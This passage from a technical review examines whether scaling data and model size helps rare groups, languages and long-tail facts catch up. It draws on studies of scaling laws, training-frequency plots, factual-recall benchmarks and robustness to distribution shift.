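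This is the study's most important result on whether more data helps rare groups catch up, and it is discouraging. The experiment was small, though, with one kind of input and a tiny model. The fixed amount of data in the model-size test is also uncertain, since the paper's text gives 10 billion tokens and a figure caption gives about 500 million.

At least two explanations fit the parallel curves. A model with 40 million parameters may have lacked the capacity to learn the features of less common varieties, so extra tokens could not help those varieties in particular. Or the varieties may have equal data exponents, as the distance-based theory predicts for equally smooth targets of the same dimension. Repeating the token test with a model of several billion parameters would help distinguish these explanations. If capacity was the obstacle, the gaps between varieties should start to change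 as tokens increase.

Larger models also failed to close the gaps, and they widened them for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. This seems to contradict the planted-task experiments, where larger models retained rarer tasks. The two results are compatible if extra capacity goes first to features that were just short of being worth storing. Those features would belong mostly to moderately common varieties, so Nigerian English would fall further behind until the models were large enough to store its features too. *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality* (Glocker, Kukk and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that fits this explanation. When English models were enlarged while being adapted to other languages, the relief from capacity limits was greatest for languages with more data.

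Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) also compared the effects of more tokens and more parameters in *ATLAS*, using pairs of languages. They trained models half on one language and half on another, and measured how many tokens these models needed to match a model trained on one language alone. Some languages, such as Spanish and Portuguese, helped each other, while others, such as English and Chinese, interfered with each other. The difference between helpful and harmful pairs appeared early in training and changed little afterwards, but interference was much weaker in larger models.

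*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) estimates how model size and the amount of web text in a language affect performance on mathematics problems in many languages. In its regression, doubling a model's parameters raised the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.99, and doubling the number of web pages in the language raised them by 0.25. Doubling model size therefore had about the same effect as four doublings of text, or roughly 15 times as much text. Marathi needed a model about three times larger to reach equivalent performance. But the estimate for text comes from comparing languages, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers collected 15 times more Marathi text.

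### A group's own data and everyone else's

A fit against computation can't separate the benefit of a group's own examples from the benefit of all the others. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, gave each its own term:

loss of group g = σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples from the group, n is the total number of examples, and δ is the group's floor. How much the group depends on its own data is measured by σ, and how much it depends on the pooled data by τ. All the constants can differ between groups. The constant τ is zero if each group has its own model, and σ is zero if group membership is irrelevant to the task.

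Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets by training on many subsets with different group sizes. When the task was to classify photographs by whether their subject moves by air or by land, pictures of animals had an own-data exponent p of 0.47 and a pooled term of practically zero, so pictures of vehicles helped almost nothing with animals. For predicting the star ratings of history-book reviews, p was only 0.074 and the pooled exponent q was 0.37, so the model learned much of what it needed from reviews of fantasy books.

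The exponents determine how much being rare raises a group's loss. If a group's share of a fixed dataset falls to a hundredth of what it was, its own-data term grows by a factor of 100^p, which is about 8.7 for the animals and 1.4 for the history reviews. Enlarging the whole dataset doesn't remove this factor if the group's share stays the same. The pooled term does shrink as the dataset grows, and where q is larger than p, a growing share of the group's remaining excess loss comes from having too few examples of its own.

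If p is the same for all groups, the formula also implies that average loss is lowest when each group's share of the training data is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. With equal σ and p = 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of the population should get about 19% of the training examples. The first examples from a group help most, so even a developer who cares only about average loss should oversample small groups.

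This advice assumes that groups need their own examples, and many don't. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025), Alloula, Jones and colleagues fine-tuned image and text classifiers on datasets of constant size, raising one group's share from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. On chest X-rays, accuracy for older patients was the same whether the fine-tuning data contained only older patients or none. On photographs of skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data included none from that source.

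Alloula and colleagues found that the distance between groups in the model's internal representation predicted a group's gain better than its rarity in the earlier training data or its initial accuracy, neither of which was a consistent predictor. They also proved a limited version of this result for the case where only the last layer is trained. If two groups have nearly the same distribution of representations within each class, changing the mix of groups in the training data can't change their accuracies much relative to each other. More data from a common group can therefore help a rare group that the model already represents similarly, but is less likely to help one that it represents differently.

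### Languages as rare groups

Languages make good test cases because their training text is easy to count. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the Chinchilla formula three times for each of six languages, using the same exponent for model size and data: with a token vocabulary built for that language, with a vocabulary shared by many languages, and for models trained on a mixture of about 400 languages.

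| Language | Unique tokens available | Exponent, own vocabulary | Exponent, shared vocabulary | Exponent, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

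The fits can't establish that languages with little text improve more slowly, although Swahili has the smallest exponent in both single-language columns. The estimated floor for Swahili is zero, compared with 0.67 for English with its own vocabulary, and a lower floor generally produces a smaller exponent. The Swahili corpus was also so small that the models trained on the same text many times. Changing only the vocabulary moved the exponent for English from 0.41 to 0.63 and for French from 0.64 to 0.45, which reversed their order. Longpre and colleagues describe the single-language curves as nearly parallel.

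The exponents in the mixture are almost equal, but the sampling method also gave the languages similar coverage. English made up 5% of the training text, most other large languages 1.4% each and Swahili 0.7%, so the experiment provides little evidence about a language that makes up a ten-thousandth of the data.

To measure how languages compete, Longpre and colleagues also trained on equal shares of 4 to 50 languages and fitted

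L = L_∞ + A × K^0.11/N^α + B × K^(−0.04)/D^β

where L_∞ is the floor, K is the number of languages and D the number of tokens in the language being tested. Adding languages raises the model-size term, because they compete for capacity, and slightly lowers the data term, because they help one another. To serve four times as many languages without raising the loss on any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times larger and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Each language would then get 32% less text than before.

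In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a different assumption about scale, multiplying the whole Chinchilla loss for a language by Θ^(−γ). Θ is the sum of every language's share of the mixture, weighted by its usefulness to the language being evaluated. They estimate usefulness with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what a language contributes when it is added to each possible set of the others. In one test, they trained two models on 50% Chinese text, one with 49.5% Japanese and 0.5% Spanish and the other with those two shares reversed. The model with more Japanese had the lower loss on Chinese.

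Because the factor multiplies the whole loss, including the floor, a poorly covered language keeps the same proportional disadvantage at every scale. In Longpre and colleagues' formula, part of that disadvantage disappears as the model grows. Cao and colleagues' law fitted their runs well, but none of the models had more than 1.46 billion parameters. An earlier law by He and colleagues also uses a constant factor for the mixture. For the largest models in the *ATLAS* experiments, its predictions were less accurate than using those models' mean loss as every prediction. That law also ignores repeated text and transfer between language families, so the constant factor may not be the cause of the errors.

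Comparisons of finished models are less controlled, and their results conflict. For *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated tasks for AI agents, such as managing email and calendars, into ten languages and tested four Qwen-3.5 models on them. The success rate in English exceeded the average for the other languages by 8.1, 7.5, 10.4 and 12.7 percentage points, in order from the weakest model to the strongest. Calculated from these gaps and the overall averages, the success rate rose from about 18% to 32% in English and from about 10% to 19% in the other languages. The gap also widened when measured by failure rates, which were 1.10 times as high outside English for the weakest model and 1.19 times as high for the strongest, but the ratio of success rates fell from 1.8 to 1.7. Some of the gap comes from faulty translation, which accounted for about a third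 of it in Caciolai and colleagues' analysis of a different model, Claude 4.7 Opus.

*M-GATE* (2026) reports the opposite trend for translation. Across successive model releases, average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for languages with little text and from 0.82 to 0.85 for languages with plenty. The second group had little room to improve, and the newer models differ from the older ones in training data as well as size. For image models, *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) found a gap of 0.114 in a smaller model and 0.143 in a larger one, but it tested only these two models and three low-resource languages.

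### How far to trust the slopes

A company deciding whether to collect more data needs to forecast a group's error, and forecasts for single tasks have a poor record. Gadre and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, successfully predicted the error of larger models averaged over many tasks. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined the 46 individual tasks in that data. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%) as the loss on general text fell. On the others, it got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

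The two results don't conflict, because irregularities in different tasks partly cancel out when averaged. But someone interested in a rare group, like someone interested in one task, can't rely on this cancellation.

Some of the irregularity comes from measurement. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used. CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, followed a clean trend in one team's data but rose and fell in the other's, where the questions had fewer answer choices. Another task seemed to have no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Held and colleagues found that question format mattered just as much on MMLU. Scale explained 28% of the variation in loss when they scored only the letter of the answer, but 61% when they also scored the answer's full text, with almost no reduction in the best accuracy. Better measurement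 may therefore correct some of the failed forecasts, though Lourie and colleagues show that even the choice of text for measuring general loss can reverse which of two training corpora looks better.

Fits for single groups are also unstable. Rolf and colleagues fitted their formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, then used it to calculate the best share of one genre in a new training set of 40,000 reviews. In ten repetitions with different pilot samples, the recommended share ranged from 0.002% to 82%. The recommended mixtures still gave a lower worst-group loss on average than equal shares, so a fit can help in choosing a mixture even when its constants are unreliable. Alloula and colleagues found power-law fits so unstable on their data that they used straight lines instead.

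On some tasks, larger models even do worse, a pattern called inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues (2023) collected eleven such tasks through a public contest. One task was to end a well-known saying with an unusual word, and larger models more often gave the familiar ending. Here a rare input looks like a very common one, and better knowledge of the common case causes the mistake. Wei and colleagues later tested models of up to 540 billion parameters in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*. Performance on six of the eleven tasks recovered at the largest sizes, while four continued to get worse. Declines and improvements in small models are therefore both weak evidence about large ones.

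*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* offers a formula for curves that bend. With a single break, the error at scale x is

a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The excess error falls with exponent c₀ well below d and with exponent c₀ + c₁ well above it. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and a negative c₁ can make the curve flatten or turn upwards. The formula fits many shapes already observed, but measurements that all lie well below d can't determine d or c₁. Coverage theory predicts such a break for any single rare item, so the error on that item may stay flat across a series of small models until the models are large enough to learn it.

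## Released models: accuracy against frequency in the training data

Researchers can also look for the effect of rarity in a single trained model. They count how often each of several thousand facts or concepts occurs in the training data, group them by count, and plot the model's accuracy for each group. The horizontal axis is logarithmic because counts span several orders of magnitude. This method uses real facts instead of invented ones and needs no new training runs, so it works for models that would be too expensive to retrain. As with groups of natural text, though, rare and common items may differ in more than frequency.

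### Counting the documents behind a question

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) applied this design to trivia questions. To answer "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a model needs text that connects Dante with Florence. They used a program that recognises named people, places and things to count the documents, in 2.1 terabytes of training text, that mention both a question's subject and its answer. BLOOM, an openly published 176-billion-parameter language model, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. The trend is log-linear, meaning that accuracy rises by a fixed amount (here about ten percentage points) each time the count grows tenfold.

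The document counts are rough. When Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the remaining 40% contained nothing useful. If the useless share varies from fact to fact, this noise makes the measured slope flatter than the true relationship between accuracy and the number of useful documents. They also discarded questions with a count of zero, which they attributed to errors by the name-recognition program, so the plot doesn't cover facts that are truly absent from the training data.

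Rare questions are not harder in themselves. People who were given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on the questions with the fewest documents, and language models showed the same pattern when Kandpal and colleagues put the right paragraph in the prompt. Rare facts could still be harder to memorise. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes one possible reason, which is that tokenisers split unusual names into many short pieces, making them harder to learn as a unit.

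Kandpal and colleagues tested causation by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web corpus C4, then training it again without the documents that matched a sample of 100 questions from each frequency group. This removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matching documents, which shows that the model's knowledge depended on those documents. Accuracy barely changed on questions with few, which the first model had already answered poorly. The experiment compared only the original number of documents with zero, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy improves when a fact goes from 100 documents to 1,000.

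Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer rare questions well. For questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Extending this trend, they estimated that matching human accuracy would take more than 10^18 parameters, although the paper's introduction gives 10^15 as its example. Letting the model look up documents took far less compute than scaling it up and helped most on the rare questions.

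### The same trend in image models

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues extended the design to images in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They tested 10 versions of CLIP, which matches images to captions, and 24 models that generate images from text. They collected 4,029 concepts, mostly objects, from 27 test sets. They counted a training example toward a concept only if both the caption and an automatic image tagger indicated that concept. Checking both mattered because the caption and the image had no concept in common in 5% to 36% of the training pairs, depending on the dataset.

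Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's count in the training data, for recognising images, finding them from captions and generating them. To test whether common concepts do well only because the training set contains near-copies of their test images, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test images from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy dropped considerably, but the trend remained. In a second control, the trend also appeared in models trained on 30 million synthetic image–caption pairs with a different mix of concepts. Neither control changed a concept's frequency while keeping the concept the same.

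The "Let It Wag!" test contains 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, with equal numbers per concept. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Some of this gap may arise because similar species are hard to tell apart, however many pictures a model has seen. Among the larger models, each additional point on ImageNet came with 1.58 additional points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet accuracy rose. At that rate, closing a 20-point gap would take another 34 points on ImageNet, but a model that already scores 70% can gain at most 30.

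Collecting another web crawl is unlikely to change which concepts are rare, so a developer who wants more examples of a rare concept, such as wormsnakes, has to look for them specifically. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between concept frequencies in four image datasets of very different size and origin. Kandpal's team had earlier found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 across five text corpora.

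### A slope across concepts is not a rate of improvement

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that models need exponentially more data for linear gains in performance. Kandpal and colleagues similarly conclude that a corpus five times larger would help little with rare facts. At ten points per tenfold increase, a fivefold increase would add about seven points. Both conclusions use a comparison between concepts in one corpus to predict how performance on a single concept would improve as the corpus grows, which is the main mistake to avoid when reading these plots.

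The prediction requires accuracy to depend only on a concept's absolute count, with the same curve at every corpus size. Suppose a concept appears in 10 documents, where accuracy is 25%, and the corpus grows tenfold with the same mix of text. The concept now appears in 100 documents, but the original plot can't show whether its accuracy would rise to the plotted value for 100 documents.

| Assumption about accuracy | Accuracy after tenfold growth |
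|---|---|
| It depends only on the number of documents | 35% |
| It depends only on the share of the corpus | 25% |
| It depends on the number of documents and on what the model learns from all the others | above 35% |

The first row corresponds to simple coverage theory. The second describes a small model whose storage is better used for other things, as in Gu's experiments with planted biographies. The third applies when training on common groups improves predictions for a rare one, as it did for the reviews of history books in Rolf's data. Developers also tend to enlarge the model along with the corpus, which raises the whole curve. Cross-sectional slopes could therefore overstate or understate the benefit of more data.

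A direct test would train the same model on nested subsets of one corpus and track the same concepts across them. The CLIP models that Udandarao's team studied allow a rough version, because their training sets range from 3 million to 400 million image-text pairs. For each training set, one could compare a concept's count with the resulting model's accuracy on it, though the sets also differ in how their creators filtered them.

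### Model size and topic frequency in one formula

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of frequency and model size together by asking 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. Because most models' training data is secret, they used the number of works on a topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, as a proxy for its frequency. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

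An automated service checked each reference's title, authors, year and other details against public databases, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two scores gave a quality score between 0 and 1. Human reviewers agreed with the checking service on 94% of their ratings, and the service never accepted an invented reference as real. One member of the team co-founded the service, so the other four did the reviewing.

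The main fit covers 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The formula explains 60% of the variation in quality. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds another 18 percentage points. Within single model families, size explains between 74% and 94% of the variation in the models' average quality.

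Making a topic 1,000 times rarer lowers the expression in brackets by 0.46 × 3, or 1.38. Making the model ten times smaller lowers it by almost the same amount, 1.48. For a model with 100 billion parameters and a topic with a million works, the formula gives a quality of 0.63. This falls to 0.30 if the topic has a thousand works, or to 0.28 if the model has 10 billion parameters instead. The last column below treats one minus the quality as the error.

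| Parameters | Quality, 1,000,000 works | Quality, 1,000 works | Relative error, rare topic to common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.3 |
| 100 billion | 0.63 | 0.30 | 1.9 |
| 1 trillion | 0.88 | 0.65 | 2.9 |

The gap in quality grows from 19 points to 33, then shrinks to 23, while the relative error keeps rising toward a limit of about 4. The limit is about 4 because the error near the top of the curve is proportional to P^(−0.64) × S^(−0.20), and 1,000^0.20 is about 4. The ratio levels off there because the equation has no term that lets the effect of rarity change with model size. A ratio that keeps rising or starts to fall might fit the data just as well.

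The coefficient 0.46 is also a slope across topics. Smith and colleagues explain the formula by superposition, in which a model recalls a fact only if its signal exceeds the interference from overlapping facts. If a larger corpus strengthened every fact's signal equally, the interference would grow too, and a model of fixed size might recall no more than before.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their proxy, the number of works on a topic, mixes how often a fact occurs with how many facts there are. A model can list ten famous papers from a field with a million works, but a topic with 32 works offers few correct answers, and the relevance score penalises references that are too broad. Their second test avoids some of this problem by using the citation counts of correctly recalled papers. The median citation count was 2,419 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for one with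 405 billion, so the larger model correctly recalled less prominent papers.

Smith and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest open model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, had a quality of 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout prevention. They estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. A more serious problem is that this model's rank correlation between topic frequency and quality was only 0.02 across all 24 topics, which they attribute to scores close to the ceiling. The contrast between these two topics, with ten references each, is therefore weak evidence about how rarity affects the strongest models in general.

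### Recall of rare facts still depends on model size

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* covers far more models and questions. Its author, Bojie Li, wrote and collected 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity, most of them about places, institutions and computer scientists. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, average accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size, though the gain depended strongly on the tier. Size explained 91% of the variation in average accuracy.

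| Tier | Points gained per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|
| 1 (best known) | 7.2 |
| 2 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 27.5 |
| 4 | 29.7 |
| 5 | 22.4 |
| 6 | 7.7 |
| 7 (most obscure) | 2.2 |

Accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%, so S-shaped curves would produce this pattern. Most models already answer the easiest questions and hardly any answer the hardest, which leaves the middle tiers with the most room to change. The estimate of 10^18 parameters by Kandpal's team is probably much too high, because a straight line fitted to the flat lower part of an S-shaped curve misses the steep part that follows.

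However, the tiers exaggerate the pattern. Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models, ranging from one with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, could answer them. For instance, a question is in tier 4 if a model with 235 billion parameters answered it and one with 32 billion did not. Li also dropped the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong. Both choices favour a strong relation with size. SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI created independently, provides a partial check. Size also explained 90% of the variation among ten open models with published SimpleQA scores.

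Newer models were hardly more accurate than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The same kind of analysis found a rise of about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning. Newer models have usually trained on more text than older ones of the same size, so the small rise in accuracy on rare facts is some evidence that extra data does little for them once size is fixed, as expected from the storage experiments. But developers have also changed the mix of text and taught many models to decline questions they are unsure about, and either change could hide a gain from more data.

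Both studies included mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Li's data, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in these models' accuracy, while the parameters used per token explained 41%. Smith and colleagues also found that these models fit the general trend when measured by total parameters. A model can therefore store many facts without needing proportionally more computation to run.

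### Which count to use

The frequency of a fact can differ greatly from the popularity of its subject. Thousands of documents may name a famous bridge, but few of them also give its opening year. Li compared how often models correctly gave an entity's name and its founding year, measuring prominence by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity. Models got 30% of names and 26% of years right for obscure entities, and 73% of names and 47% of years right for prominent ones.

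Similar differences appeared between fields and kinds of fact. Models were much more accurate on the founding years of journals than prominence alone would predict, and much less accurate on those of towns. For 345 computer scientists, citation counts and a related measure of impact together explained only about 35% of the variation in how many models recognised them. Models recognised researchers with distinctive names about twice as often as those with common East Asian names. Some of the unrecognised researchers appeared famous only because the database had credited them with the citations of a namesake in another field.

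Li concludes that accuracy depends on how many documents state the particular fact and tie it to the right name. This "effective mention frequency" is a sensible explanation, but Li did not measure it. Kandpal's team came closer to measuring it by counting documents that contain both the subject and the answer. Among questions with fewer than five such documents, the count for the subject alone or the answer alone no longer correlated with accuracy. Popularity measures are therefore least reliable for rare facts, which are the most important ones to classify in these studies.

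### Factual accuracy of current models

Scores on general factual benchmarks have risen quickly. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. SimpleQA's creators deliberately kept questions that GPT-4 and some later models tended to miss.

Such a score counts both wrong answers and refusals as failures, although only a wrong answer is evidence of a false belief. The *SimpleQA Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, shows how much this can distort comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%, so the difference in their raw scores was weak evidence of what each had stored. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction to guess when unsure. Refusals fell from an average of 15% of questions to under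 1%, and the group withdrew its earlier scores. Li's results have the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6% of the questions and the later Claude Sonnet 4 only 51.1%, but the later model declined 85% of the tier 5 questions, while the earlier one declined 15%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, reports accuracy and false answers separately. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. GPT-5.5 led an earlier 2026 leaderboard with 57%. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than eleven points.

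Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, with 54 to Fable 5.1's 46. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones, which implies that it is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Fable 5.1 answers about 68% of the questions correctly, so it must answer about 22% wrongly. When Gemini 4 Carbon doesn't give a correct answer, it gives a wrong one only 11% of the time, so it must answer about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. It recalls fewer facts than Fable 5.1, but its answers are more reliable.

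These benchmarks can't show whether accuracy on rare facts is catching up with accuracy on common ones, because their published scores don't group questions by how often the facts appear in the training data. An eleven-point gain could come entirely from moderately rare facts, with no improvement on the rarest. Counting the training documents that mention each fact would settle this for models with open training data, but not for the leading commercial models.

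### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it has stored the fact. Calderon and Yona (2026), in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, tested storage and recall separately. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and wrote ten questions about each. To test storage, they gave a model the text that originally surrounded the fact and had it complete the missing fact. To test recall, they asked for the fact directly, in several wordings and in both directions, such as asking for a book's author and for the author's book.

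Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this measure, but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, failures fell to 11% or 12%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) attributes more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to failed recall. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models had stored far more of the facts, but recall failures persisted and made up a larger share of their errors.

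Calderon and Yona also compared the least popular fifth of the facts with the most popular fifth. Models had stored the two groups at fairly similar rates, but the gap in recall was considerably larger. Reasoning narrowed the recall gap, and in models trained to reason, it recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with only 5% to 15% of those they had not stored. Accuracy on direct questions can therefore overstate how many rare facts a model hasn't stored, and part of the slope in a frequency plot may reflect differences in recall rather than storage.

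The storage test may count some facts as stored when they are not, because the surrounding text can narrow down the answer enough for a good guess. Wikipedia facts are also a mild test of rarity, because even an unpopular article states its facts clearly and copies of Wikipedia are common in training data. Li's hardest tiers ask about rarer facts, such as the research field of a computer scientist with only a few dozen citations. The strongest models correctly answered about 22% to 28% of the questions in the hardest tier, some perhaps by luck, and reasoning before answering did not improve accuracy there.

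## Tests on data from a different distribution

Researchers can count how often the training data mention a city or show a species of bird, but it is much harder to count examples that resemble a photograph from an unfamiliar camera or a scan from another hospital. Instead, they test many models on both held-out data from the training distribution and data from a different one, then plot each model's out-of-distribution (OOD) score against its in-distribution score. If the points lie close to a single curve, the in-distribution score predicts the OOD score, and the slope of the curve gives the share of each in-distribution improvement that carries over to the OOD data.

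### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 models on data from a different distribution than their training data. Many were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One of the shifted test sets was CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers collected later by closely following the original procedure. Even a shift this mild can lower accuracy, as a standard network loses eight to nine percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, which was collected in a similar way.

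The relation between the two accuracies is straightest on a probit scale. This scale replaces an accuracy with z, the point below which a standard normal variable falls with that probability, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. The fitted line is

z_OOD = slope × z_ID + offset

where ID stands for in-distribution. R² is the share of the variation in OOD scores that the line explains.

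| Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2, a re-collection of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet-V2, a re-collection of ImageNet | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras at new sites, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicts accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 along the same line for deep networks and for older methods such as nearest-neighbour lookup. Miller and colleagues trained networks on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. The smaller subsets gave lower accuracy on both tests, and every network stayed on the line. More data from the same source therefore reduces OOD error on these tests, but only by as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy predicts.

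Miller and colleagues explain the line with a simple geometric model. Two classes form clouds of points with spread σ, centred at μ and −μ. For a linear classifier with weights θ, z is θ·μ/(σ|θ|), the distance from a cloud's centre to the decision boundary in units of σ. The shift multiplies the centres by α and the spread by γ, and moves the centres in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to θ, so this movement hardly changes z. The shift therefore multiplies every classifier's z by about the same factor, α/γ, which is the slope of the line.

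### When in-distribution error halves

Miller and colleagues also simulated this model with a slope of 0.7. The errors below follow from that slope, with an offset of zero.

| In-distribution error | OOD error | Relative error (OOD to in-distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27.8% | 1.4 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 1.8 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 2.5% | 8.5% | 3.4 |
| 1.25% | 5.8% | 4.7 |

Each time the in-distribution error halves, the OOD error falls by about a third. With a data exponent of 0.3, halving the in-distribution error takes about 10 times the data, and halving the OOD error takes about 60 times. From the second row on, the gap between the two errors shrinks in percentage points, but the ratio of OOD error to in-distribution error keeps rising. The results can therefore follow a perfectly straight line while the model becomes steadily less reliable on unfamiliar inputs relative to familiar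 ones.

The slope of 0.7 was chosen for the simulation, and real slopes vary between distribution shifts. On the line for standard ImageNet models, an error of 11.7% on the original test corresponds to about 20.3% on ImageNet-V2, which is 1.7 times as high. People do about equally well on both sets, so the new images are unlikely to be simply harder to recognise or wrongly labelled.

### Effective robustness

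If better models do better on both tests, a rise in OOD accuracy is poor evidence that a particular training method makes models robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore subtracted the gain that ordinary accuracy already predicts. They call the remainder effective robustness:

effective robustness = OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted from in-distribution accuracy

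The prediction comes from a line fitted to standard models on logit axes, which are similar to probit axes. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used a method intended to improve robustness. Most of these methods gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts. A model's resistance to artificial blur, noise and simulated weather was weakly correlated with its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24). Resistance to adversarial attacks, which change an image slightly to fool the model, was essentially uncorrelated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = −0.05).

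A network can also have high effective robustness despite poor OOD accuracy. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points in a test of whether predictions stay correct across neighbouring video frames. Yet among networks of the same design, those with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than those without it. Their ordinary accuracy had fallen so far that even their poor OOD accuracy was above the line.

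The main exception was training on much larger and more varied datasets, although the gains on ImageNet-V2 were small. A network trained with 300 million additional images lost 7.5 points on ImageNet-V2 instead of the 8.6 the line predicted, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points. Another network trained on the same 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.2 points. Taori and colleagues also cut the ImageNet training set by factors of 2 to 32, and separately reduced the number of classes. Neither change affected effective robustness, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 results on random subsets.

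The choice of test images can greatly change the slope. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, misclassified. Models weaker than that network score close to chance on them. For stronger models, each additional point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Much of this gain is an artefact of how the images were selected, though a developer could easily mistake it for a breakthrough in robustness.

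### Variety of training data

CLIP attracted attention because its accuracy on several shifted versions of ImageNet was much higher than its accuracy on ImageNet itself would predict. CLIP differed from earlier models in many ways, so in 2022 Fang and colleagues tested five possible causes: the size of the training set, the variety of its images, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive training objective. They attributed the robustness mainly to the variety of the training images and found that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

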